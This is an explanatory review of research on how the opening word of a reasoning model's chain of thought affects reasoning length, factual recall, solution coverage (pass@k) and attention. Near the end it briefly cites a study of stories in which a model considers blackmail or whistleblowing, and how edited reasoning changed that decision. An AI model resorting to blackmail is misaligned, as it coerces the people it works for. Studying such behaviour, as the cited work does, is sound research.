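The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, about the same as the share of errors it removed in mathematics. It helped most with obscure facts and with questions that reversed the order in which Wikipedia mentions the two names.

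These figures don't capture the kind of failure that Nguyen and colleagues found, where a model knows a fact but gets it wrong after reasoning. Calderon and colleagues classify a stored fact as directly recalled if the model knows it without reasoning, whatever happens when reasoning is on. A model that answered "Athens" directly but "Thessaloniki" after 500 words of reasoning would still count as recalling the capital of Greece.

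### Easy facts and hard facts

Both sets of results can be right, because a model has more to lose on easy facts. Let a be the model's accuracy when it answers briefly, g the probability that longer reasoning corrects a wrong answer, and s the probability that it spoils a right one. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,g - a\,s$$

As an invented example, suppose that reasoning corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. On hard questions with a = 20%, accuracy rises by 15 points. On easy ones with a = 95%, it falls by almost 4 points, although both rates are the same. At a = 95%, reasoning lowers accuracy if s is more than about a nineteenth of g.

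Capital cities are presumably near the easy end. SimpleQA-Verified is near the hard end, as Gemini-2.5-Flash gets only one in five of its questions right without reasoning. For base-7 sums, the default leaves room for improvement and there is a reliable way to check, so g is large and s should be small.

The experiments also make different comparisons. A model that begins its thinking block with "To" still writes something before its answer, whereas Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. A short thinking block might be better for factual questions than a long or empty one.

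Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found signs that the default reasoning on factual questions is too weak rather than too long. They asked four reasoning models to think step by step. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, this improved recall by 1.1% on TriviaQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions. The same request didn't help on the MATH problems, and accuracy fell in three models. The gains are small, but we would expect the opposite pattern if reasoning models generally overthought facts and underthought calculations.

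### Helpful filler and harmful facts

Gekhman and colleagues also studied what in the reasoning helps a model recall facts. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%.

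Empty text can help because each extra token gives the network another pass in which to process the question, and later tokens can draw on the results through attention. Writing "Let me think." once helped less than repeating it, so the benefit doesn't come only from switching to reasoning mode. In one example, the model had to give the year in which the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and was wrong again after a single "Let me think.", but it gave the correct year, 2018, with either real reasoning or long filler.

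On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved with added filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. The response about Thessaloniki is well below that length, so if the 1.5B model behaves roughly like Gemini, length alone is unlikely to have caused its mistake, and the content of the reasoning is a more likely cause.

Filler of any length fell short of real reasoning over the full range of k, and related facts seem to account for much of the difference. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave a wrong name. Given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. Given filler of the same length instead,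 it named the seventh king.

When the recalled facts are false, the same process can mislead the model. Gekhman and colleagues used a web search to check the facts in each response. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of responses with only correct facts reached the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could explain part of this gap, since they make both false facts and wrong answers more likely. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared the two groups of responses within each question. They plotted the accuracy of the group with false facts against that of the group without, and fitted lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86 for the two sets of questions, where 1 would mean no difference. These slopes may exaggerate the difference, because each group could contain as few as ten responses. Accuracies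 measured on so few responses are noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even if the groups don't differ. Even a real difference wouldn't show that false facts cause wrong answers, since a model that is already heading for a wrong answer may also invent facts to support it.

The response about Greece could be an example of either. The model mentions Thessaloniki before it has invented anything about the city, but it then makes false claims about the city's location, and these become its reasons for choosing Thessaloniki.

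Keeping only the responses whose facts were all confirmed by the web search would have raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A filter like this would have removed the response about Thessaloniki, but it needs a search engine, which could have answered the question by itself.

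## Why the first word selects a way of reasoning: mixed training data and lost solutions

The R1-distilled models reasoned at length about capital cities but solved sums in base 7 directly, roughly the reverse of what each task needs. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data. Some of it came from DeepSeek-R1, which backtracks, and some from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that tends to solve problems directly. Each training example pairs a question with a finished response but doesn't explain why that question received a direct solution or a backtracking one. On a new question, the distilled model has to start in one style or the other, and its first token largely commits it to that style. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the model never learned a sound rule for this choice, so it relies on weak cues such as the wording of the question.

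*Reasoning modes* calls a point in a text a fork in the road when several continuations could work but the text so far doesn't contain enough information for a model to learn which one to take. A fork can be as small as the next algebraic step or as large as the choice between writing a program and reasoning in words. The paper gives the example of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof multiplies the known primes together and adds one, and the rest follows fairly easily. But the proof doesn't explain how Euclid thought of that number, so neither a reader nor a model trained on the proof learns this from it.

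The hypothesis also predicts that if training pushes the model to commit to one path at each fork, probability will concentrate on a few paths, and correct solutions that begin differently will become rare.

### The data behind the distilled models

DeepSeek's description of its training data fits this account only roughly. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 600,000 reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of R1, while the 200,000 others, which include writing, translation and factual questions, came from the process that produced V3's training data. The two sources therefore covered mostly different tasks, so one can often tell an example's source from the type of question.

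Some of V3's examples also included reasoning, because DeepSeek prompted V3 to write out its thinking in a conversational tone before answering. In the printed example, a request for a short poem, the thinking begins "Okay, I need to help the user". The same group included factual questions, which may be why the distilled models deliberate when asked for the capital of Greece.

Direct solutions to arithmetic problems appear at an earlier stage of training. To create data for the start of R1's training, DeepSeek had V3 answer very simple sums after showing V3 examples in which the thinking for 5 + 4 takes three short sentences. The intermediate version of R1 may have learned the short style from this data and passed it on to the distilled models.

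### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, changed a model's training data and trained it again to test whether the data give an opening its effect. They used Olmo-3-7B, whose training data are public, in its base version, which has had no separate training to follow instructions or to reason. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a middle stage of its training.

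Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that stage and repeated the training. When forced to begin with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, almost the same as with "Okay" (38.3%). A model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% after "Chicken", and in one response it invented a problem about chicken nuggets.

"Okay" still worked even though the edited data no longer contained it, probably because the model had learned the association before the middle stage. The effect disappeared only when Wang and colleagues gave the word a different use, replacing the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The model then responded to a forced "Okay" by writing another question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

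With its original training, Olmo shows the same contrast as the distilled models. It used phrases that signal checking in 97% of responses that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". Its hidden states moved closer to those for textbook-style mathematics after "To" and to those for synthetic reasoning after "Okay".

DeepSeek built one of its distilled models on Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues found no opening that made the original Llama model reason effectively, but "Okay" does so in the distilled version. The word's effect there probably comes from the distillation data.

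This is good evidence that an opening gets its meaning from the text that followed it in training. It doesn't show how a model learns to choose between openings, or whether the model loses solutions as it learns.

### Measuring lost solutions with pass@k

Nguyen and colleagues measure lost solutions with pass@k. For a problem with n samples, of which c are correct, they estimate it as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

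The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no correct solution. With n = 10 and c = 2, eight samples are wrong, so pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. Of the 252 ways to pick five samples, 56 include only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. The score for a test is the average over its problems.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that substituting the observed accuracy for p in 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives estimates that are consistently too low. For the observed accuracy of 0.20, the formula gives 0.67.

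At large k, pass@k measures coverage, the range of problems a model can solve given enough attempts. Training can improve accuracy on a single attempt while reducing coverage. Suppose every problem has two possible first steps, only one of which leads to the correct answer, and a model picks between them at random on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 0.50 and its pass@5 is 0.97. If training then makes the model always pick the same step for a given problem, and that step is right for 60% of problems, pass@1 rises to 0.60 while pass@5 falls to 0.60.

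*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports this pattern in models fine-tuned on written solutions. Pass@1 rose but pass@k quickly fell, and later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k.

### Solving equations forwards and backwards

To see whether forks cause the loss, Nguyen and colleagues created problems in which they could remove the fork and leave everything else alone. In a small example from *Reasoning modes*, n is 10 and the other variables depend on it along two branches:

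| Branch ending in h | Branch ending in x |
| --- | --- |
| m = n + 12 | l = n + 19 |
| k = m + 3 | j = l + 17 |
| h = k + 4 | x = j + 2 |

The question lists all the equations without marking the branches, and asks for x. A forward solution starts with n = 10 and computes l = 29, j = 46 and x = 48. But after n the model could just as well compute m, which leads to k and h but never to x. A reverse solution starts from x, substitutes for j to get x = l + 19, then substitutes for l to get x = n + 38, which is 48. The model never has to choose between branches in this direction, because each variable depends on only one other.

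The question contains enough information to choose l, since you can trace the equations back from x. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, explain why a model may fail to learn this. During training it predicts each step with the correct earlier steps in view, so after the first step it only has to follow the branch it is already on. This easy rule predicts nearly the whole solution, which leaves too little signal for the model to learn to look ahead. The model memorises the first steps of its training problems, and on new problems it picks a branch at random, as *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes. When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct earlier steps during training, models did learn the first step.

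Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, on 6,400 such problems with two branches of length ten. With reverse solutions, both models soon reached almost perfect pass@k at every k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 improved steadily over 16 passes through the data, while pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. The models also became very confident in their first step, whether it was right or wrong. Their choice of branch could depend on an irrelevant cue, the order in which the equations were listed.

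Reverse solutions might be easier, so Nguyen and colleagues also trained the models on forward solutions that began with an explanation of the choice. After 16 passes, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a pass@1 of 0.93 and EvoLM-1B had 0.80, and both had a pass@32 of 1.00. The explanation lists the variables that the answer depends on, from the last back to the first, and then names the branch. In writing it, the model therefore carries out the backward search before it chooses a branch.

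The same loss of coverage appeared with reinforcement learning in models first trained on forward solutions, but not in models first trained on reverse ones.

### Code and prose in the same training set

The equations differ from the choice between "Okay" and "To" in one important way. Only one branch leads to x, whereas linear and backtracking reasoning can both lead to the right answer. A second experiment comes closer to that situation. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned models on GSM8K questions with solutions from two existing collections, one in Python code and one in prose. Half the solutions were code and half were prose in both of these arrangements:

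- Across problems: each problem has solutions in only one form, and the two forms balance over the whole set.
- Within each problem: each problem has solutions in both forms.

When each training problem had solutions in only one form, either code or prose, pass@1 kept rising during training, but pass@k at large k rose and then fell sharply. The model came to answer some test questions almost always in code and others almost always in prose. When each problem had solutions in both forms, the model kept using both, and pass@k at large k dropped only a little. Olmo-7B, a larger model from another family, behaved the same way.

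The overall amount of variety was equal, so its arrangement must have made the difference. But solving each problem in two forms also guarantees at least two solutions per problem, which may be a simpler explanation than the mixture of forms. The number of solutions seems to matter even when the form doesn't change. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In repeated sampling on new puzzles, the model found 47.1% of the valid solutions after training with one example solution per puzzle, and 76.6% after training with eight.

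### Sampling among the eight likeliest openings

If the model has lost solutions because it no longer picks the openings that lead to them, forcing those openings should recover the solutions. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B on part of MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics questions with solutions, and tested them on GSM8K. For each sample, they picked the first token from the eight most likely tokens, with equal probability, and let the model continue as usual.

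Early in training, sampling among the eight openings made little difference to pass@k. Later, pass@k declined under default decoding, but sampling among the openings kept it substantially higher. Both methods used the same weights, so the model could still produce solutions that default decoding missed.

Raising the temperature also makes samples more varied, but it affects every token. In the table, the first number is for the eight openings and the second is for a temperature of 1.3.

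| Model | Passes through the data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4 | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8 | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| EvoLM-1B | 1 | 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.26 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| EvoLM-1B | 4 | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
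| EvoLM-1B | 8 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.80 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that changing the opening is better than adding randomness everywhere. That is true after one pass, when a higher temperature greatly reduces accuracy. After eight passes the gap is one or two points, and for EvoLM-1B the higher temperature is slightly ahead at pass@64. Yet default decoding has lost coverage in these late stages, so this is when there are solutions to recover. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the solutions survive than that changing the first token is the only good way to recover them.

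The case for singling out the first token is stronger in larger models. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin with first tokens of different probability ranks. On GSM8K, the most likely first token had an average probability of 0.653 and led to 87.69% accuracy. The twentieth most likely had a probability of about 1 in 77,000 and still led to 85.41%. Even at a temperature of 2.0, eight samples would include that twentieth token only 1.4% of the time, and the high temperature would also make the choice of every later token more random.

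Accuracy hardly depends on the opening in Kim and No's model, which is not a reasoning model with two competing styles. The opening does affect accuracy in the R1-distilled models, so sampling evenly across openings could lower their pass@1 on some tasks even where it raises coverage.

### Suppressed or forgotten

If a model is very unlikely to generate the opening of a solution, it will almost never produce that solution, even if it would complete it well. Forcing the opening therefore directly tests whether the model can still complete the solution but rarely starts it, or can no longer complete it.

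Zhou and Li did this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at two points in its reinforcement learning on Countdown. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285, but the share of valid solutions that the model found in 320 samples per puzzle fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Zhou and Li picked 28 cases in which the model had begun a valid solution with a particular number and operation at step 50 but never did so at step 275, and they wrote that beginning into the response, in the style of "Let me try: 4 *". The later model then completed a valid solution in 52.9% of attempts, against 47.5% for the earlier one, so there was no sign of forgetting. Unlike "Okay", such a beginning gives away part of the answer, but both versions of the model received the same help.

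An opening can also bring out an ability that a model rarely uses before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that forcing Olmo-3-7B to begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%.

It is less certain whether the R1-distilled models have suppressed solutions of this kind. The recovery test of Nguyen and colleagues used models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and MetaMathQA dates from 2023, before R1, so its solutions are unlikely to contain much backtracking. Zhou and Li measured coverage in the R1-distilled 7B model. Averaged over six mathematics tests, its pass@64 was 0.795, compared with 0.754 for Qwen2.5-7B, and its first calculations were more varied. This does not rule out a loss, because DeepSeek built the distilled model on a different base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Comparing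 the distilled model with that base, with and without forced openings, would settle whether it has suppressed solutions.

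## Changing only the first word of reasoning already under way

The first word of a response can affect later reasoning through the text it leads to, or directly through attention. Lin and colleagues' experiment with "To" can't separate these two effects, because the word and the text after it changed together.

Liu and colleagues separated them by letting a model reason for a while, changing only the first word, and letting it continue. Let z be the original opening, z′ its replacement and K the number of tokens so far. If the opening mattered only through the text it led to, the continuation would have the same distribution with either word:

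$$p(y_{K+1}, y_{K+2}, \dots \mid x, z', y_2, \dots, y_K) = p(y_{K+1}, y_{K+2}, \dots \mid x, z, y_2, \dots, y_K)$$

In fact, changing the word alone can shorten or lengthen the remaining reasoning several times over.

### The experiment

Liu and colleagues used the same three R1-distilled models as Nguyen and colleagues. When the first word was not forced, "Okay", "Alright", "To" and "First" began 92.1–96.8% of the models' responses on GSM8K and at least 99.8% on MATH-500. These four words also began every response on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks, and on FOLIO, where the task is to judge whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises. The share of each word varied from test to test.

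Other models also concentrate their probability on a few first tokens. Kim and No found that the version of Gemma4-31B trained to follow instructions put nearly all of its probability on one first token, while the base version spread it fairly widely.

The main experiment had four steps:

1. Force each of the four openings on every question and record the reasoning.
2. Keep the first 50, 100, 150 or 200 tokens, but replace "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" or "First", or the other way round.
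3. Sample three continuations and count the tokens of reasoning that remain, with a limit of 8,192 for the whole chain of thought.
4. For comparison, average the rest of the original reasoning with two new continuations of the unchanged text.

In one GSM8K problem, a pet shop owner buys goldfish for 25 cents each and sells them for 75. After a week he is 45% short of the price of a $100 tank, and the model must find how many goldfish he sold. The 7B model's original reasoning begins "Okay, so I need to figure out". After the first 200 tokens it continues for another 659, working out the answer, 110, and rechecking it several times, including whether 55% of $100 is $55. When "First" replaces "Okay" and the next 199 tokens are unchanged, the model generates 224 more tokens and reaches 110 with less rechecking. Two further samples took 218 and 309 tokens.

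### The word and the text both matter

The table shows the results when Liu and colleagues kept 50 tokens. Each cell gives the mean number of remaining tokens and the accuracy. Where the word changed, the figures are averages over the two replacement words.

| Test and model | Text and word from "To" or "First" | Same text, word changed to "Okay" or "Alright" | Text from "Okay" or "Alright", word changed to "To" or "First" | Text and word from "Okay" or "Alright" |
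| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | 118 / 82.8% | 740 / 85.8% | 309 / 87.0% | 1,609 / 88.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen 7B | 120 / 92.0% | 181 / 93.2% | 360 / 94.6% | 1,138 / 95.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 108 / 71.3% | 289 / 75.9% | 574 / 85.0% | 1,504 / 88.5% |
| MATH-500, Qwen 1.5B | 354 / 66.5% | 2,800 / 77.5% | 1,620 / 74.8% | 3,503 / 78.0% |
| MATH-500, Qwen 7B | 333 / 75.8% | 1,765 / 86.5% | 1,892 / 87.8% | 2,960 / 88.3% |
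| MATH-500, Llama 8B | 337 / 58.6% | 2,246 / 77.9% | 2,244 / 79.5% | 3,253 / 81.7% |

In every row, changing only the first word changes the length of the remainder. In the 7B model on GSM8K, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cuts the remainder from 1,138 tokens to 414, while accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 94.8%.

The text matters too, since those 414 tokens are still more than three times the 120 that follow when both the word and the text come from a short opening. The word and the text also reinforce each other. In the same model, a long opening adds about 60 tokens to text that began with "To" or "First", but almost 800 to text that began with "Okay" or "Alright".

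A related experiment shows that reasoning text can preserve a hint's influence after the hint is removed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14B R1-distilled model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They then removed the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model continue. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Liu's team also kept the text and changed what had led to it.

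The extra reasoning improves accuracy more on MATH-500 than on GSM8K. On GSM8K, changing "To" or "First" to "Okay" raises accuracy by one to five points. On MATH-500, it raises the 7B model's accuracy from 75.8% to 86.4% and the Llama model's from 58.6% to 78.1%. The first sentences of each solution are the same with either word, so the gain must come from what the model does later, such as checking a step or trying another method.

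Changing a long opening to a short one lowers accuracy surprisingly little. On MATH-500, switching to "To" shortens the 7B model's remaining reasoning by more than a quarter, and its accuracy moves only from 88.3% to 88.4%. The Llama model loses 2.4 points and the 1.5B model 4.5. The limit of 8,192 tokens may hide some of the loss, because Liu and colleagues count unfinished reasoning as wrong, which penalises the longer, unedited responses most. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the 7B model scored 92.9% on the same test with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

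### Keeping more of the text

The effect of a short opening weakens as the kept text gets longer, but it doesn't disappear. In the 7B model on GSM8K, changing a long opening to "To" cuts the remaining reasoning to 36% of its usual length with 50 tokens kept, 45% with 100, and 47–48% with 150 and 200. On MATH-500, the figure rises from 72% to 81%. The 7B model's reasoning after "Okay" and "Alright" always ran past 200 tokens on these two tests, so every figure includes all 500 questions.

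The results for short openings don't allow the same comparison. A chain of thought that began with "To" or "First" had to be at least 200 tokens long to be included at 200 tokens, and most on GSM8K were shorter. For the 7B model, the number of questions falls from 500 at 50 tokens to 170 at 200 tokens. The remaining questions are harder, so accuracy with the original word falls from 92.0% to 82.8%. The edited and unedited results can still be compared fairly at a given length, because both cover the same questions.

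A direct GSM8K solution is usually almost finished after 200 tokens. In one problem, a blacksmith has 288 kg of iron left over and needs 2 kg for each horseshoe. By the time Liu and colleagues change "First" to "Okay", the 7B model has only two divisions left to do. It finishes in 91 tokens instead of 68, and most of the extra tokens go to a sentence explaining why it divides by four. On average, the rest of this model's GSM8K solution grows from 43 tokens to 75, and accuracy stays at about 83%. On MATH-500, where more work remains after 200 tokens, the rest of the solution grows from 240 tokens to 1,104, and accuracy rises from 71.3% to 79.9%.

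### Weaker effects on code

The changes are much smaller on coding. With 200 tokens kept, a short opening makes the rest of the reasoning 5–13% shorter on HumanEval, and a long one makes it 23–59% longer. The corresponding ranges on FOLIO are 15–42% shorter and 71–204% longer.

The opening word has less effect on code, even when the experimenter forces it at the start. On HumanEval, the three models average between 1,622 and 2,910 tokens after "First", and 1.3 to 1.7 times as many after "Okay". On FOLIO, reasoning is three to six times as long after "Okay" as after "First". Perhaps "First" doesn't lead to a terse style on programming tasks. In one printed example, the 7B model begins "First, I need to write a Python function" and goes on to discuss negative numbers and other special cases.

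The lengthening on HumanEval may also be slightly exaggerated, because Liu and colleagues included a short-opening chain only if it had finished within the limit, but didn't require this of the edited continuations. Accuracy usually changes by no more than a few points. The main exception is the Llama model, whose accuracy rises from 76.1% to 85.4% when "Okay" replaces a short opening after 50 tokens.

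### Where the two openings predict different words

To find out where the first word has its effect, Liu and colleagues computed the model's next-token probabilities twice at each position in the reasoning, once with "First" at the beginning and once with "Okay". They kept all the text in between the same. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the two sets of probabilities differed.

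This measure builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions p and m over the same tokens, that is

$$D(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

It is zero when p and m are equal and grows as m becomes a worse prediction of tokens drawn from p. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares p and q with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(q \,\|\, m)$$

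Suppose the next token can only be "Wait" or "So". After one opening the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and after the other they are 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each token, so

$$D(p \,\|\, m) = 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

By symmetry, D(q‖m) is the same, so J is about 0.37. With natural logarithms, J is at most ln 2, about 0.69, which it reaches when no token can follow both openings.

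Liu and colleagues found that a tenth of the positions accounted for 69–82% of the total divergence in the three models on GSM8K and MATH-500. These positions were more common near the start, but some came much later.

We should expect some concentration of the divergence whichever word we change, because much of a mathematical solution is predictable. When the model has just written "17 − 5 =", the next number is almost certainly 12 after either opening, so the divergence is close to zero. The divergence can be large only where the model has more than one plausible continuation. Measuring it again after changing some other early word would show how much of the pattern is specific to the opening.

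The sensitive positions also attended more to the first word. On average, a position in the top tenth for divergence attended to it more than 77–82% of positions in the same chain of thought did. The rank correlation between divergence and attention was 0.32–0.40, where 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0.25–0.38 after Liu and colleagues removed the linear trend with position. *Mid-Think* (2026) reports that in another model, Qwen3-8B, later tokens attended more to "Okay", when it was present, than to any other opening token.

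High attention alone doesn't prove influence. Many language models have attention sinks, tokens that receive a great deal of attention regardless of their content. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes the most common case, the first token of the whole string. The opening of the reasoning comes after the question, but a similar effect could inflate the attention it receives. A constant sink wouldn't explain why attention rises at the sensitive positions in particular, though something else about those positions might. Testing whether the model uses the information it attends to there requires intervening on the attention.

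### Blocking attention to the first word

In the first intervention, Liu and colleagues let the model reason as usual but computed J at every position. Whenever J was above a threshold, they set the attention score for the first word to minus infinity in every attention head of every layer. Because e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the first word then received no attention weight, and all the weight went to the other tokens.

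They tried thresholds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. In the example with "Wait" and "So", assuming natural logarithms, J passes 0.05 when the openings change the probabilities from roughly 66% and 34% to the reverse, and 0.2 when they change them from about 80% and 20% to the reverse.

On GSM8K and MATH-500, blocking narrowed the difference in length between reasoning after "First" and reasoning after "Okay" by 51–96%. It applied at 0.6% to 23% of positions, depending on the model, test and threshold. In the 1.5B model on MATH-500, the difference narrowed mostly because blocking lengthened the reasoning after "First".

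The problem about Djibo's sister comes from this experiment. With a threshold of 0.05, Liu and colleagues blocked attention at 37 positions in one response and 20 in the other. The 7B model then used 178 tokens after "First" and 168 after "Okay", compared with 125 and 1,030 without the blocking. Both responses now continue with "let me break this down step by step", do the same subtraction and stop at the answer, 28.

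Blocking attention at any position might disturb the model, so Liu and colleagues also tried blocking it at every third position. This affected more positions than any of the thresholds, but it narrowed the gap less in every model on both mathematics tests. The next table gives the difference in mean length, in tokens, between "Okay" and "First" on the other two tests.

| Test and model | No blocking | Every third position | J above 0.05 |
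| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FOLIO, Qwen 1.5B | 1,388 | 1,182 | 454 |
| FOLIO, Qwen 7B | 643 | 469 | 227 |
| FOLIO, Llama 8B | 743 | 630 | 174 |
| HumanEval, Qwen 1.5B | 807 | 595 | 600 |
| HumanEval, Qwen 7B | 1,175 | 722 | 739 |
| HumanEval, Llama 8B | 978 | 621 | 650 |

Results on FOLIO follow the same pattern as those on mathematics. On HumanEval, blocking every third position does as well as using a threshold of 0.05, or very slightly better. But the threshold selected fewer than 7% of positions, so it achieved nearly the same result with much less interference.

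The control shows that sensitive positions matter more than ordinary ones, but not that they matter because they are sensitive to the first word. The model is also unsure what to write at these positions, so any method that picks out uncertain positions might work equally well. Blocking attention at the most uncertain positions, regardless of their J, would be a stricter test.

### Borrowing the other opening's predictions

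The second intervention changes how tokens are sampled and leaves attention unchanged. The reasoning still begins with "First", but whenever J is above the threshold, the next token is sampled from the probabilities the model would have computed if the reasoning had begun with "Okay". Otherwise, the model samples as usual. Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse.

On the two mathematics tests, borrowing predictions from "Okay" made reasoning that began with "First" 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. Borrowing from "First" made reasoning that began with "Okay" 53–90% shorter. Lengthening the reasoning took very few borrowed predictions, between 0.8% and 3.8% of positions at a threshold of 0.2.

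On FOLIO, this reproduces most of the original difference in length. The 7B model averages 283 tokens after "First" and 926 after "Okay". With a threshold of 0.05, borrowed predictions raise the average after "First" to 743 tokens, which closes about 70% of the gap. They lower the average after "Okay" to 305, nearly the length for "First".

Borrowing at every third position again had less effect on mathematics and FOLIO, but it is a weaker control here. It misses about two thirds of the sensitive positions, and where J is close to zero, the two sets of probabilities are almost identical, so borrowing there changes almost nothing. A smaller effect is therefore unsurprising. On HumanEval, it sometimes had a larger effect than the thresholds. For example, it lengthened the 7B model's reasoning after "First" from 1,622 tokens to 2,606, while the thresholds gave between 2,346 and 2,425, though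 with borrowed predictions at fewer than 2% of positions.

The blocking intervention shows that the model's attention to the first word affects the length of its reasoning. The borrowing intervention shows that different choices at a few positions are enough to change that length. Once the model has written a borrowed token, it stays in the text and can lead to a check or a second method without further influence from the opening.

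### What still separates "First" and "Okay" after blocking

Even when it worked best on mathematics, blocking left some of the gap, and in the worst case it left almost half. One reason is that positions below the threshold still had access to the first word, so later positions could pick up its influence indirectly from the information stored there. The two openings also still led to somewhat different text.

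Blocking also began early in the reasoning, where sensitive positions are most common. Some of the narrowing may therefore have come from the first few dozen tokens, where the opening sets the style of the text. If so, blocking would mostly have kept the two texts from diverging early, rather than stopped the model from using the word later.

The replacement experiment shows that the first word still has an effect after 199 unchanged tokens. But it doesn't show whether the model still attends to the word directly at that point, because changing the word also changes the hidden states of every later token, even when those tokens stay the same. It would help to combine the two experiments by keeping 200 tokens of reasoning, changing only the first word, and blocking attention to it only after the 200th token.

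### Text that the model did not write

With its first word changed, the reasoning about goldfish begins "First, so I need to figure out", which the model would not normally write. The reasoning about the blacksmith begins "Okay, determine the total amount of iron available". A forced "Okay" at the start is equivalent to one the model generates itself, but not when the text after it was generated from a different opening.

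Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have produced it at that point, and on-policy if it could have. They compared the two in stories where a model considers blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other chains of thought, had small, unpredictable effects on the model's decisions. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. A model may also notice the edit, as frontier models sometimes did in Wang and Mahajan's *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

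If foreign text generally has less effect, Liu's results may understate the influence of the first word. The results are also hard to explain as confusion alone. A confused model might stop early or go on too long, but there is no obvious reason for it to do one after "First" and the other after "Okay". Accuracy also stayed high after most changes, which is further evidence against a general breakdown. Still, the exact sizes of the effects could depend on how awkward the new beginning is. One could test this by computing how probable the kept text is after each opening, then checking whether the effect is the same for the least awkward combinations.

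### Evidence from a model with other teachers

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for other families of models, since all three models they tested were trained on DeepSeek's text. The three results are not independent, because the models could all have picked up the same peculiarity of DeepSeek's writing.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from Olmo-3-7B, whose reasoning data came from several models, including QwQ and Gemini. They compared the hidden states in its responses with those for about 12,700 training documents, and counted how many of the ten closest matches came from synthetic reasoning. On MATH-500, the share was 92% at a forced "Okay" and 59% in ordinary responses. About a thousand tokens later, it was 71% with the forced "Okay" and 64% without it. The effect lasts in this model too, but the text after "Okay" was free to change, so these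 figures combine the influence of the word with that of the text that followed.

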